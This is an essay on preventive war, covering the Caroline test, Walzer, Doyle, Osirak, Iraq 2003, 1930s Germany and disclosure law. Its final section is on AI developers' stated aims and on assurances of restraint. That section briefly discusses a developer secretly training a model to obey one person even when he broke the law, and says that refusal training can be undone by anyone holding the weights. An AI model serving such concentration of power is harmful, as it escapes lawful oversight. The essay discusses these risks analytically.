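Nineteenth-century diplomats settled on a much narrower test. In 1837 troops from Canada, then under British rule, crossed into the United States and seized the *Caroline*, an American steamer that a band of rebels had leased. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote to the British envoy in 1841 that such an act required an overwhelming need for self-defence, with no choice of means and no moment for deliberation. The force also had to be proportionate. *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book* reports that Webster thought the raid met none of these conditions, but that he eventually accepted a British apology. His wording became the usual definition of an imminent threat in customary law, the body of rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

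The UN Charter of 1945 looks stricter still, because Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this rules out every first strike. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015), a chapter in an Oxford handbook, distinguishes anticipatory self-defence, in which a state is virtually certain when, where and by whom an attack will come, from preventive self-defence, which requires no such certainty. Many governments and scholars accept anticipatory self-defence as lawful. The strategist Colin Gray called preventive action "legal, or legal enough", but acknowledged that on this reading the law puts no real limit on going to war.

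The political scientist Michael Doyle considers the *Caroline* test too strict. In the discussion published as Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008), he said he had found only one case that came close to passing it, a Dutch move on 8 December 1941 to preempt a likely Japanese attack. Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967 does not pass because Israel still had time to deliberate, even though Egyptian forces had massed on the border and Egypt had ordered out the UN observer force.

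The philosopher Michael Walzer used the 1967 war to argue for a looser test in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He allowed a first strike when the other side has shown a manifest intent to injure and is actively preparing to do so, and when waiting would greatly increase the risk. The test depends less on how soon the attack will come than on what the other side is doing. Growth in power counts only as part of preparing to do harm, so a state that arms steadily without threatening anyone never meets the conditions.

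### The argument for acting earlier

Someone who wants to intervene before Walzer would allow it has to establish five things:

1. The growth will probably lead to grave harm.
2. Waiting will make it impossible to stop, or far costlier.
3. Milder means will not work.
4. The harm done by intervening is proportionate to the harm it prevents.
5. The intervener has the authority to act.

The argument needs all five, so moderate doubts about each add up. An intervener that is 80% sure of each of the first three, and has no reason to think they are correlated, should be only about 51% sure that all three hold.

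Doyle proposed four standards that cover much of the same ground. Lethality is the amount of harm expected, in lives and goods, and likelihood is the chance that it will happen. Legitimacy combines proportionality, necessity (using no more force than needed) and deliberation with other states. Legality depends on whether the threatening state has broken the law, for example by acquiring weapons in breach of a treaty, and on whether the response stays as close to the law as it can. Doyle hoped that governments would use the standards to argue from one case to the next, as lawyers do, rather than apply them as a formula.

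Prediction is the weakest part of most arguments for prevention. Harold Koh, a law professor and former American official who debated Doyle at the Carnegie Council, met the North Korean leader Kim Jong-il over three days in 2000. Kim made many threats, and Koh could not tell whether he would carry them out. Koh said a clever lawyer could have made what he heard fit all four of Doyle's standards. He thought later years had shown that an attack would have been a mistake. But North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, so an advocate of prevention could cite the same case in support.

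Some officials have answered that the possible harm is too great for its probability to matter much. According to Wachter, Vice-President Dick Cheney held that even a 1% chance of an attack with weapons of mass destruction justified striking first. By the formula used earlier, if a mistaken attack would kill 50,000 people, acting on a 1% chance makes sense only if a correct attack would save about five million. A nuclear war could kill that many, but many states would meet a 1% threshold for suspicion.

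A better reply is that some predictions are well founded. Dipert (2006) argued that a few preventive wars could be morally justified, depending on what the attacker was in a position to know. McMahan adds that some kinds of evidence predict future crimes better than a single past crime does. Doyle would look for a pattern of rapacious behaviour and a refusal to give guarantees. But all of this is evidence of what the growing state intends, so it cannot support an argument that relies on power alone.

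Advocates of the second premise usually point to the 1930s. Churchill, quoted in *The "Bush Doctrine"*, saw "no merit" in putting off a war that the safety of the state required. But Germany had already broken treaties, for instance by sending troops into the Rhineland in 1936, so Britain and France would not have needed to base their case on its growing power.

The 2002 US National Security Strategy, the source of the Bush Doctrine, called for stopping hostile states "before they are able to threaten or use weapons of mass destruction". Doyle objected that the same reasoning would have justified attacking the Soviet Union and China just before they acquired nuclear weapons. Both acquired them and neither has used them in war, which makes the cold war a counterexample to that reasoning.

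Still, a state can benefit from a powerful weapon without using it. Doyle thought Saddam Hussein would have remained deterred from attacking the United States or Israel. But if Iraq had possessed long-range weapons of mass destruction when it seized Kuwait in 1990, other countries would probably have let it keep Kuwait. This version of the premise is more persuasive because it does not require the rising state to be suicidal. It resembles the decisive tenth step in the earlier example.

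Critics of the third premise argue that a preventive war can never be a last resort, because a distant danger leaves time to try something else. McMahan thinks that last resort can't mean waiting until every alternative has failed, since there would always be one more to try. On his reading, war must be necessary, and it may be necessary now if the threat can no longer be averted once it becomes imminent. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that a distant danger doesn't rule out war as a last resort. The intervener still needs grounds for thinking that milder measures would fail, and it will seldom have good ones unless it has tried some of them.

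### Who gets hurt, and what other states learn

On the fourth premise, McMahan describes a country whose leaders are secretly planning to attack in a year, while its soldiers train at their bases and suspect nothing. By planning the attack, the leaders have made themselves liable to force, meaning that attacking them to prevent the crime would not wrong them. It is harder to say what the soldiers have done to become liable. On the usual theory of just war, people become legitimate targets by posing a threat. Soldiers in peacetime pose none, so on this theory a preventive war would have no legitimate targets.

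McMahan thinks the usual theory is mistaken, and he looks for a way to hold the soldiers responsible. They chose to serve, which committed them to obey, and they have had the bad luck to serve leaders who are planning an unjust war. He admits that this does not cover soldiers who joined at gunpoint, would refuse to fight, or will have left the army before the war begins. The attacker cannot tell these soldiers from the rest, so it knows it will kill some people who are innocent in every relevant sense. If the soldiers also had good reason to trust their government when they joined, the threat must be even graver for a preventive war to be proportionate.

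If a country's power is growing but its leaders have planned no aggression, neither they nor their soldiers meet his conditions, so a war to keep the country weak would have no legitimate human targets.

Preventive wars can also do harm by setting a precedent. In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban asked what would happen if every state were allowed to fight distant threats, and concluded that wars would become too frequent and too routine. He would accept a narrower rule that, under certain conditions, allowed war against serious threats from rogue states. It would not cover threats to a country's hopes of a higher standard of living, or threats whose seriousness did not result from the target's deliberate actions.

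A general licence to strike growing rivals could multiply wars. Suppose, hypothetically, that one side is growing in each of 40 pairs of rivals, that two pairs will go to war if nobody strikes first, and that governments are right 90% of the time when they judge whether a rival is dangerous. If they strike whenever they judge a rival dangerous, they will attack 1.8 dangerous rivals and 3.8 harmless ones on average. They will also fail to foresee 0.2 wars, which brings the total to 5.8 instead of two. This argument would be weaker if preventive wars were smaller than the wars they replace, as they might be. But the total could also be higher, because harmless states may not stay harmless when they know that their neighbours may attack them for growing. Koh called this the hall of mirrors, in which each side strikes because it thinks the other expects it to.

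Luban's narrower rule avoids most of these wars if governments apply it honestly. But someone has to decide which states are rogues, and a government that wants a war cannot be relied on to decide fairly.

### Who may authorise prevention

The UN Security Council can lawfully authorise preventive action, from sanctions to invasion, if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes it. Doyle objects that the council has sometimes failed to act when it should have, as in Rwanda. He proposes that a government take its case to the council first. If the council wrongly refused, the government would go to its own legislature, make a last diplomatic effort, and only then act alone. National and international commissions would later review its actions.

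Koh would rule out this last exception. He compared the law against first strikes to a red traffic light. A driver who runs the light to avoid killing a busload of children has broken the law, but can plead necessity afterwards. Koh argued that people who know they are acting illegally have a reason to stop as soon as they can, whereas people given permission in advance will find that more and more cases fit it. He also warned that any state could use Doyle's exception, which would put unilateral force in the hands of "the least rational calculator". Doyle replied that he too was describing how to break the law, and that he would rather have a president argue the case in public beforehand than look for excuses later.

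The two men would probably excuse many of the same acts. Koh's rule seems a safer standard for judging conduct because it leaves less room for creative argument. But it works only if someone can hold the lawbreaker to account, and no court could have tried the United States over Iraq.

*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, proposes a way to hold states accountable for using preventive force or opposing its use. Under their scheme, a state that wants to use preventive force must first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body evaluate the action afterwards. The state faces sanctions if its claims prove false or its force excessive, and states that opposed the action face sanctions if they turn out to have been wrong. If the council blocks the proposal, the state can take it to a coalition of democracies with similar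 rules.

Penalising both kinds of error is attractive because states currently face little penalty for casting a veto. But it is hard to evaluate a war that did not happen, and powerful states have little reason to sign up. Buchanan and Keohane themselves had become more sceptical about letting a coalition of democracies authorise force by the time they wrote *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*. Brookings' *Preventive War a Useful Tool* gives such a coalition a more modest role, arguing that a government that cannot persuade other democracies of its case should take that as a reason to hesitate.

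### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that Israel had to strike before it started up because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over the city. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Iraq, unlike Israel, had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it had accepted international inspections.

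The raid plainly fails the *Caroline* test, since any Iraqi bomb was years away. Whether it meets Walzer's conditions is less certain. Iraq was openly hostile to Israel, but observers disagreed about whether the reactor was part of a weapons programme and whether Iraq could have diverted its fuel without inspectors and French technicians noticing. Proportionality is the strongest part of Israel's case. McMahan notes that the attack targeted a facility rather than people, and that Israel timed it to keep casualties low.

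Whether Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor worked is still disputed. Defenders say that without it Iraq might have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons programme, and that within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. If that is right, the attack removed a visible reactor that might have become dangerous but prompted a hidden programme that did. An intervener relying on the second premise therefore has to consider how the target will respond to an attack, as well as what it would have done if left alone.

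### Iraq, 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, arguing mainly that it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. American-led investigators later found no stockpiles. They concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, but that Saddam Hussein hoped to revive his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

The first premise turned out to be false, but several governments' intelligence services believed at the time that Iraq had the weapons. A rule requiring only that the danger seem likely might therefore have permitted the invasion. The third premise gave clearer grounds for not invading, because UN inspectors were working in Iraq and had asked for more time, and sanctions were limiting what Saddam could build. Doyle told the Carnegie Council that the invasion was unjustifiable for this reason.

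The planners also misjudged proportionality. Koh recalled that they had combined the worst forecast of the threat with the best forecast of the war, which they expected to finish quickly for $50 billion. The war cost many times that and lasted years. Its stated purpose shifted from weapons to regime change and spreading democracy, which made it harder to say how much force was enough.

Koh contrasted the authorization of the war with that of the 1991 expulsion of Iraq from Kuwait. In the earlier case, the American government first obtained a Security Council resolution and then asked Congress for permission to enforce it, so the resolution limited what the troops could do. In 2002 the government went to Congress first, and once Congress had approved, it had little reason to bargain with France or any other council member.

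*The Future of Preemption* (The American Interest, 2005) proposed keeping preventive force as an option while giving up unilateral wars of regime change. Osirak gives this proposal some support, since a raid on one building puts far fewer lives at risk than an invasion. But limiting the force used does not improve the evidence of a threat. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, their main targets included nuclear sites, and they did not invade. Reichberg and Syse still judged, using an argument from Grotius, that the attacks failed the moral test (*Preventive war is wrong*, 2025).

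### Imminence when there is no last moment

An army massing on a border may give a few days' warning of an attack, but a slow build-up may never reach a point where an attack is imminent. An actor that eventually becomes too strong to resist may not need to attack at all. Under the *Caroline* test, outsiders could then watch the whole build-up without ever gaining a right to use force.

One response is to redefine imminence as the last good chance to act. McMahan's reading of necessity suggests this definition, and Doyle asks for a "last clear chance". In 2012 the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem proposed a similar approach to terrorist groups, under which whether an attack was imminent would depend partly on the likelihood of another chance to act.

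The last-chance test works best when the build-up contains a clear break. Loading fuel into the Osirak reactor would have been one, because bombing it afterwards would have endangered the people of Baghdad. In a smooth build-up, the last chance is hard to identify. Suppose that a strike would have a 90% chance of success this year, 85% next year and 80% the year after. None of these years is the last chance, but in each of them someone could truthfully say that the odds are about to get worse. The test could then justify an attack almost as soon as the growth began.

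Having a last chance to prevent something does not show that it was going to happen. A last-chance test must therefore include evidence of intent at least as strong as Walzer requires. Without that evidence, the test amounts to Gentili's right to decide for oneself what to fear.

Vattel suggested a more useful way to deal with gradual growth. When a neighbour builds fortresses and gathers troops in peacetime, he wrote, other states should ask it to explain. If they have good reason to doubt its sincerity, they can demand guarantees, and a refusal may justify striking first. The demand creates a definite event to respond to, which a gradual build-up lacks, and gives a harmless state a way to avoid an attack.

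Refusal is imperfect evidence, however, because a state may keep inspectors out to protect ordinary military secrets or to hide its weakness. The investigators in Iraq concluded that Saddam had been evasive partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. For a refusal to count as evidence, the demand must also be one that a harmless state could accept. If a government asks its rival to disarm while keeping its own army, a refusal proves very little. Vattel limited the right to demand securities to cases where the neighbour had given grounds for suspicion.

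### A lower standard for milder measures

Most outsiders who worry about a growing power are not considering war, and it would be strange to require moral certainty before they could ask questions. Vattel always permitted trade preferences because every state is free to grant favours as it likes. The same reasoning covers alliances and refusals to sell weapons. These measures withhold something the growing power had no right to receive, so reasonable suspicion may be enough to justify them, and growth alone can create that suspicion.

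Measures that take something away from the other side need more justification. Sabotage that breaks machines violates a state's sovereignty and destroys its property, though it may kill nobody. The people responsible for the programme are more plausible targets for such harm than soldiers who know nothing about it, so McMahan's objection has less force against sabotage. But justifying sabotage still requires evidence that the particular programme is dangerous.

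The sanctions that Doyle praised for containing Saddam also contributed to severe hardship among Iraqi civilians, who had no say in his weapons programmes. A broad embargo that lasts for years may need a justification closer to the one for war.

Doyle's preferred example of a lesser measure is the 1962 naval blockade of Cuba. He considers the blockade justifiable prevention, but not an invasion. The Soviet missiles had not yet changed the balance irreversibly, and a blockade left both governments time to negotiate. It was still an act of force against ships that had attacked nobody, and it might have led to nuclear war if a captain on either side had reacted differently. The standard for a milder measure must therefore account for how the other side may respond.

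## Declared aims and staged plans as evidence

Walzer allowed a first strike only against a state with a manifest intent to injure, and most other tests for intervention also depend on what the actor building up power wants. Sometimes that actor announces its aims, or even publishes a staged plan. Outsiders then have to decide how far to believe the announcement.

### How much a statement is worth

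A leader with modest aims may boast to please supporters or frighten a rival, and a leader with large aims will usually deny them. Aims and leaders also change. A statement is therefore evidence that an actor intends to complete a long series of steps only if actors with that intention are more likely to make the statement than actors without it.

In the ten-step example, where the intervener loses 4 from each step and 10 from stopping the series, acting at step one is worthwhile if the chance that the series will continue is above 1/6. Suppose the intervener initially puts that chance at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and the expanding actor then publishes a plan for all ten steps. The intervener should now act if a committed expander is more than 3.8 times as likely as anyone else to publish such a plan. If the ratio is six, the odds rise to 6 to 19, or 24%, which is enough to justify acting.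 If it is three, they rise only to 3 to 19, or 14%, and the intervener should wait.

The same plan does less to justify intervention if it comes to light later, because the required ratio rises with each step. The ratio would have to be above 8 at step five and above 57 at step eight, unless the completed steps had already raised the intervener's estimate.

The likelihood ratio tends to be high when the statement is risky for the speaker. Announcing a planned conquest warns the victims, so few leaders would do it unless they meant it or badly needed the support of people who liked the idea. Repeating the aim over many years also strengthens the evidence, provided that circumstances changed and the speaker had reasons to drop it. Repeating a slogan ten times in one campaign adds very little. The best support comes from preparations that are useful only for the declared aim. An island state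 that says it will invade its neighbour is more believable if it builds landing craft than if it buys rifles, which it could also use to defend itself. If the statement and the preparations are independent and each have a ratio of 3, together they raise a prior probability of 5% to 32%.

The absence of a published plan can also be evidence. If 60% of committed expanders would publish a plan and only 10% of other actors would, finding no plan lowers the estimated probability that an actor is a committed expander from 5% to 2.3%. But expanders who see that publishing a plan invites intervention will stop doing so, and outsiders will then learn nothing from the absence of a plan.

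### Whether outsiders can know intentions

Some scholars think outsiders can learn very little about intentions by any method. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), based his theory partly on the assumption that states can never be certain what other states intend. Rosato (2014) defended a similar view against its critics in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, and summarised the argument in an *International Security* policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015).

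Rosato argues that only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they can lie about them. He also rejects indirect ways of inferring those plans. A state's goals do not reveal its plans, because a state that wants only security may seek it by eliminating its rivals. Arms cuts could signal peaceful aims, but great powers rarely make large ones. States also cannot easily prove their good faith by buying defensive weapons, because governments can disagree about which weapons are defensive, as they did at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference. Peaceful states may even hide their intentions and act tough to deter attackers. Future intentions are harder still to judge, because leaders may change their minds or be replaced.

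Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) disputed these conclusions in *Correspondence*. Rosato's argument is strongest against anyone who claims to be certain, but an intervener rarely needs certainty. In the ten-step example, it needs to know only whether the chance of continuation is above or below 1/6, and fairly weak evidence can settle that. His point about future intentions is harder to answer, because a long series may outlast the government that began it, and what one leader says at step one may be poor evidence of what a successor will do at step eight.

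Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines what governments rely on when they judge an adversary's intentions. She studied more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British views of Nazi Germany, and American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and under President Reagan. She found that leaders often gave great weight to private assurances and to their impressions of the other leader in face-to-face meetings. In theory, they should have ignored statements that are easy to make and looked for actions that require a large sacrifice or limit what the state can do later. When they did consider such actions, they tended to interpret them in light of what they already believed.

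Intelligence services relied mainly on counts of weapons. Their reasoning was sometimes circular, since American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then inferred Soviet intentions from the estimates. Reagan and his secretary of state had fundamentally changed their view of the Soviet Union by mid-1988, but the coordinated intelligence estimates did not change until mid-1989. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger never changed his mind, despite the sacrifices Mikhail Gorbachev made to reassure the United States.

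Yarhi-Milo found that officials in the same government, looking at the same act, often disagreed about whether it was a signal, so a clear signal cannot be counted on to settle an argument. She did not try to establish who had judged intentions correctly, and three cases are too few to show which method works best.

A government may wait even when it suspects hostile aims. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), Edelstein argued that leaders tend to put off dealing with long-term threats because they are uncertain about them and can benefit from cooperating in the meantime. He told Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018) that he had found a lot of early cooperation between rising and declining powers, which theories of great-power rivalry did not explain well.

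A patient rising power can exploit this. In the 1920s Britain was preoccupied with its economy, and the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, understood that early aggression would damage Germany's long-term goals. He reassured other governments, and they eased the restrictions of the Versailles treaty. Edelstein commented, in a post by Zeringue (2017), that Stresemann's sincerity mattered less than the fact that his assurances helped other powers feel comfortable. Outsiders could not have learned much from his moderation, because a German leader planning a war for the 1940s would have had good reason to behave the same way.

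### Germany, 1933 to 1938

Adolf Hitler is the usual example of a leader who announced his aims and was not believed. In *Mein Kampf*, published in 1925 and 1926, he called for Germany to take land in the east, at Russia's expense. This was fairly strong evidence by the tests above, because he wrote it for his own followers, it was bound to alarm foreigners, and he repeated the theme in speeches for years.

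As chancellor he also made many statements to the contrary. He signed a non-aggression pact with Poland in January 1934 and a naval agreement with Britain in June 1935, and he insisted that he wanted only to correct the wrongs of the 1919 peace settlement. These assurances deserved less weight than the book, because a man planning a war would have every reason to give them. But observers could also reasonably wonder whether he still believed what he had written in his thirties after a failed putsch.

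Historians disagree about whether Hitler was following a plan. In the debate reprinted in *Was World War II the Result of Hitler's Master Plan?* (Hillgruber and Kershaw), Andreas Hillgruber argued that Hitler had settled on a programme by 1928. Germany would first expand in central Europe, as far as possible without war, and then defeat its neighbours one at a time and conquer European Russia. After that it would acquire African colonies and an Atlantic fleet to prepare for a struggle with the United States in the next generation. The extermination of the Jews was central to the programme.

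A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1961 that Hitler was an opportunist with no blueprint for aggression. Ian Kershaw takes a position between Taylor's and the view that Hitler followed a plan. He holds Hitler responsible for the policy that led to war but stresses that forces inside and outside Germany influenced his decisions. According to the Historical Association's *Nazi aggression*, some historians read Hitler's books only as statements of broad aims.

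Much of the evidence for a plan became available too late to help anyone in the 1930s. Hillgruber relied heavily on a second book that Hitler wrote in 1928, which was still unpublished when Hitler died. Hillgruber also thought that the programme was so radical that the German public did not take it in, although Hitler proclaimed it in speeches from 1926 to 1930.

Whether a plan exists matters less to an intervener than the historians' dispute suggests. An opportunist who keeps meeting weak resistance may also take all ten steps, but he differs from a planner in how he responds to resistance. Yarhi-Milo defines an opportunistic state as one that gives up its aims when it expects to lose too much by pursuing them. A modest show of force might therefore have stopped Hitler if he was the opportunist Taylor described, but might only have delayed him if he was following the plan Hillgruber described.

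On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, German territory from which the Versailles treaty barred them. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, took this as proof that Germany could not be trusted to keep treaties. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, still thought Germany's aims were limited. Evans, in *Hitler and the origins of the war, 1919-1939*, notes that Britain and France saw no good reason why a sovereign state should not station troops on its own soil.

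Both reactions were defensible. The move showed that Hitler would break a treaty, but almost any German nationalist would have liked to make it, so it was weak evidence of whether he wanted only equality for Germany or also wanted to conquer Russia. If Hillgruber is right, this ambiguity was deliberate. The early steps matched complaints that many Germans shared and many foreigners thought fair, and the slogan of a struggle against Versailles hid the larger aims. The union with Austria in March 1938 was ambiguous in the same way, since most Austrians welcomed it.

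Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, judged Hitler's aims better than most of his colleagues did. By mid-1934 he had concluded from Hitler's writings, German broadcasts and the militarising of German society that Hitler was determined to overturn the settlement in eastern Europe soon. He urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves". But he had from the start been more hawkish about Germany than they were, so his success is only limited evidence for his method.

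The chiefs of staff relied on estimates of Germany's readiness for war, and the dates they gave changed. In late 1937 they thought the German army was unlikely to consider itself strong enough for a land offensive before 1939–40. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942. That November the military attaché in Berlin correctly predicted war in the autumn of 1939.

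Chamberlain, by then prime minister, had a sensible test. He told colleagues in March 1938 that Hitler's policy was to bring Germans into the Reich and leave other nationalities out, so seizing the whole of Czechoslovakia would not fit it. Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, had proposed another test in July 1937, saying he would not believe that Germany had aggressive intentions against Britain unless it went back on the naval agreement.

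Hitler failed both tests, but too late for either to give much warning. He occupied the Czech lands in March 1939, six months after the Munich agreement had taken away their fortified borders, and he renounced the naval agreement six weeks later. Hillgruber says that Hitler had in effect broken the naval agreement that January, when he decided to build a fleet with ten capital ships and 249 submarines. That preparation was informative because Germany hardly needed such a fleet to unite German-speakers in central Europe.

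In September 1938, Chamberlain relied on personal impressions after he had set his test and before Hitler failed it. Yarhi-Milo quotes a letter Chamberlain wrote to his sister after meeting Hitler, in which he said he had seen ruthlessness in Hitler's face but believed Hitler would keep a promise. Some members of his cabinet thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence than these impressions.

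Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that Britain appeased Germany mainly to gain time to rearm or find allies, rather than out of misplaced trust. They distinguish this from appeasement meant to settle grievances for good and from appeasement of a lesser threat in order to face a greater one. In their view, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected to have to fight eventually, but believed that by 1936 the military balance already favoured Germany and that rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade.

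The ten-step example assumed that the loss from intervening is always 10, but a government that buys time to rearm may reduce it. If rearmament cuts the loss to 6 by step five, the bar at that step is 0.10 instead of 0.30, lower than it was at step one. A government could then be right to let four steps pass even if it understood its rival's intentions perfectly. Waiting works only if the intervener grows stronger faster than the expanding actor does. Radar and new fighter aircraft had improved Britain's position by 1939, but Germany had also been arming and had gained Austria and the Czech lands.

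Other scholars have challenged this account, including Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) in *Correspondence*. *When states appease* attributes the policy to Chamberlain's domestic priorities, which conflicted with demands for more security spending. According to an essay published by the History News Network, he believed that the declaration he signed with Hitler at Munich was the start of lasting trust between the two countries. His letter to his sister supports this, since he had no reason to mislead her. The most likely reading is that Britain rearmed in case Hitler was lying, while Chamberlain hoped he wasn't. Evans concludes that appeasement may have been the only feasible policy until early 1939, though it was based on a misreading of Hitler's aims.

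### How company law deals with gradual accumulation

Governments have to guess at each other's aims, but American law requires some investors to declare theirs. An investor can gain control of a listed company by buying small blocks of shares, none of which looks important. Under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must file a public form, Schedule 13D. Since February 2024 the buyer has had five business days to do so. The buyer must state in it the purpose of the purchase and any plans to buy more shares, replace directors, or merge or break up the company, and must amend it within two business days if the facts change materially.

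Investors who do not seek control can usually file a shorter form, Schedule 13G. If such an investor later decides to seek control, it must file the longer form and may not vote its shares or buy more until ten days after filing. The rule addresses changing aims, which Rosato considered the hardest part of the problem. It allows the change but gives others time to respond.

The law also allows lawsuits over false statements, but that does not make these statements reliable. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Elon Musk, alleging that he had disclosed his stake in Twitter 11 days late in 2022 and had saved at least $150 million by buying shares in the meantime from people unaware of it. His first filing was on the short form for passive investors. He filed the longer form the next day and agreed to buy the whole company three weeks later.

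Merger law deals with series of small acquisitions that may each do little harm to competition. Under the Merger Guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in December 2023, the agencies may examine a whole series of acquisitions when one deal is part of it. They look at the firm's past deals, including those it failed to complete, and at documents that reveal its plans. The commission's new leadership kept the guidelines in force in February 2025. The guidelines explain how the agencies intend to apply the law, but they do not bind courts.

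The commission had already used this approach against U.S. Anesthesia Partners, which it sued in September 2023 for buying more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas and then raising prices. In May 2024 a judge let the case against the company proceed but dismissed the claims against the private equity firm that had created it. By then the firm held only a minority stake.

These rules work because a regulator can demand internal documents and a court can punish lies, but nobody can compel honest answers between states. The rules also don't require anyone to judge the buyer's motives, because a 5% stake is enough to trigger a duty to explain. Vattel similarly thought that a neighbour building fortresses should expect to be asked why.

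### What AI developers say they want

AI developers are unusually open about what they plan to build. Patell and Guest note that several American companies say they are trying to make systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced internal goals of building a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely to meet these goals.

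OpenAI's declared goal of building an automated researcher is strong evidence that it means to keep building more capable systems. The company has pursued advanced AI since 2015, and it has made very large commitments to buy computing power, which would make little sense if it planned to stop. An automated researcher is also a step towards recursive self-improvement, so the goal is relevant to how fast later steps might come.

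The announced target is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI wants to dominate anyone. A company that wanted to cure diseases, or simply to make money, might announce the same target. If nine in ten developers with a secret wish to dominate would announce such a target, and eight in ten of the rest would too, the announcement should raise a 5% suspicion only to 5.6%.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came closer to the question of power in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), where he argued for stopping China from buying large numbers of advanced chips. He wrote that if China could not get them, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most powerful models. Because AI can help to make better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", though he said it was unclear whether the lead would last.

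The lead Amodei had in mind belonged to a group of countries, and he did not propose that Anthropic should rule anyone. But a Chinese official would have little reason to find this comforting. In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he had supported a strategy in which democracies would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that cooperated. That is a declared aim of lasting advantage over a rival, though it comes from a private citizen who cannot commit the American government. Foreign governments may not distinguish his aims from Washington's, especially since the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each.

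Promises of good behaviour are at least as hard to interpret. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". A company with bad intentions would readily make the same promise, so outsiders can learn little from the promise alone.

In September 2017, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman sent Elon Musk an email that later became public through his lawsuit against the company. They warned that the structure under discussion could let him become a dictator if he chose. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final system, but they answered that his conduct in the negotiations had shown how much absolute control mattered to him. They may have been wrong about Musk, and they had their own interests in the negotiation, but they were right to consider his conduct, because the terms on which someone seeks control are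 more informative than his account of why he wants it.

Outsiders would need similar evidence to tell a developer that wants to dominate from one that wants to build. A developer that meant to dominate might remove every check on its chief executive, or keep its strongest system secret while using it against competitors. Secrecy can have an innocent explanation, such as preventing theft, but it would be much harder to find one for secretly training a model to obey one person even when he broke the law.

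Intent may also matter less here than in ordinary rivalries. A developer with no wish to dominate could build a system that made domination possible, and then change its mind or lose control of the system to a government. Even a sincere statement of present aims cannot assure a rival that neither will happen.

### How a leading state could show restraint

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They identify two difficulties. A country's good behaviour while other states can still retaliate is weak evidence of how it would behave once they no longer could. Its aims may also change when its leaders change, or when its leaders discover how much they could now get away with.

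States usually show good faith by making a sacrifice that an aggressive state would refuse to make. Suppose an aggressive state expects to gain 100 by dominating its rivals, and can avoid a preventive war by giving up 20 to look peaceful. It will do so, because it still comes out 80 ahead. Sacrifices that are the same whatever a state does later therefore fail to distinguish peaceful states from aggressive ones, whether they are made at once or in instalments. An aggressive state may even be willing to give up more than a peaceful one, since it has more to gain from being left alone.

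A penalty only for states that break their word is more promising, but in this example it would have to exceed 100. Public promises put a government's reputation at stake. However, American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think some reputational penalty would remain, but that it would probably be too small to make a promise credible by itself.

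They see more potential in a deposit that the United States would forfeit if it broke its commitment and recover if it kept it. This does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish. A large enough deposit would be hard to find, particularly if AI brings such rapid growth that today's fortunes come to look small. Governments also have little experience with such arrangements.

The strongest assurance would be to make domination impossible, for instance by building AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons or will reliably refuse to help. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and anyone with access to its weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A rival would have to verify that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed, which might require intrusive monitoring of American data centres.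 Even a system that looked harmless could contribute to research that later produced a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits.

Some weaker measures could begin sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. This would be a signal, although a government might find the commitment easy to circumvent. Regular diplomacy is weak evidence of American intentions because it requires little sacrifice, but it would let American officials find out whether rivals believed them and give rivals a chance to notice if American aims were changing.

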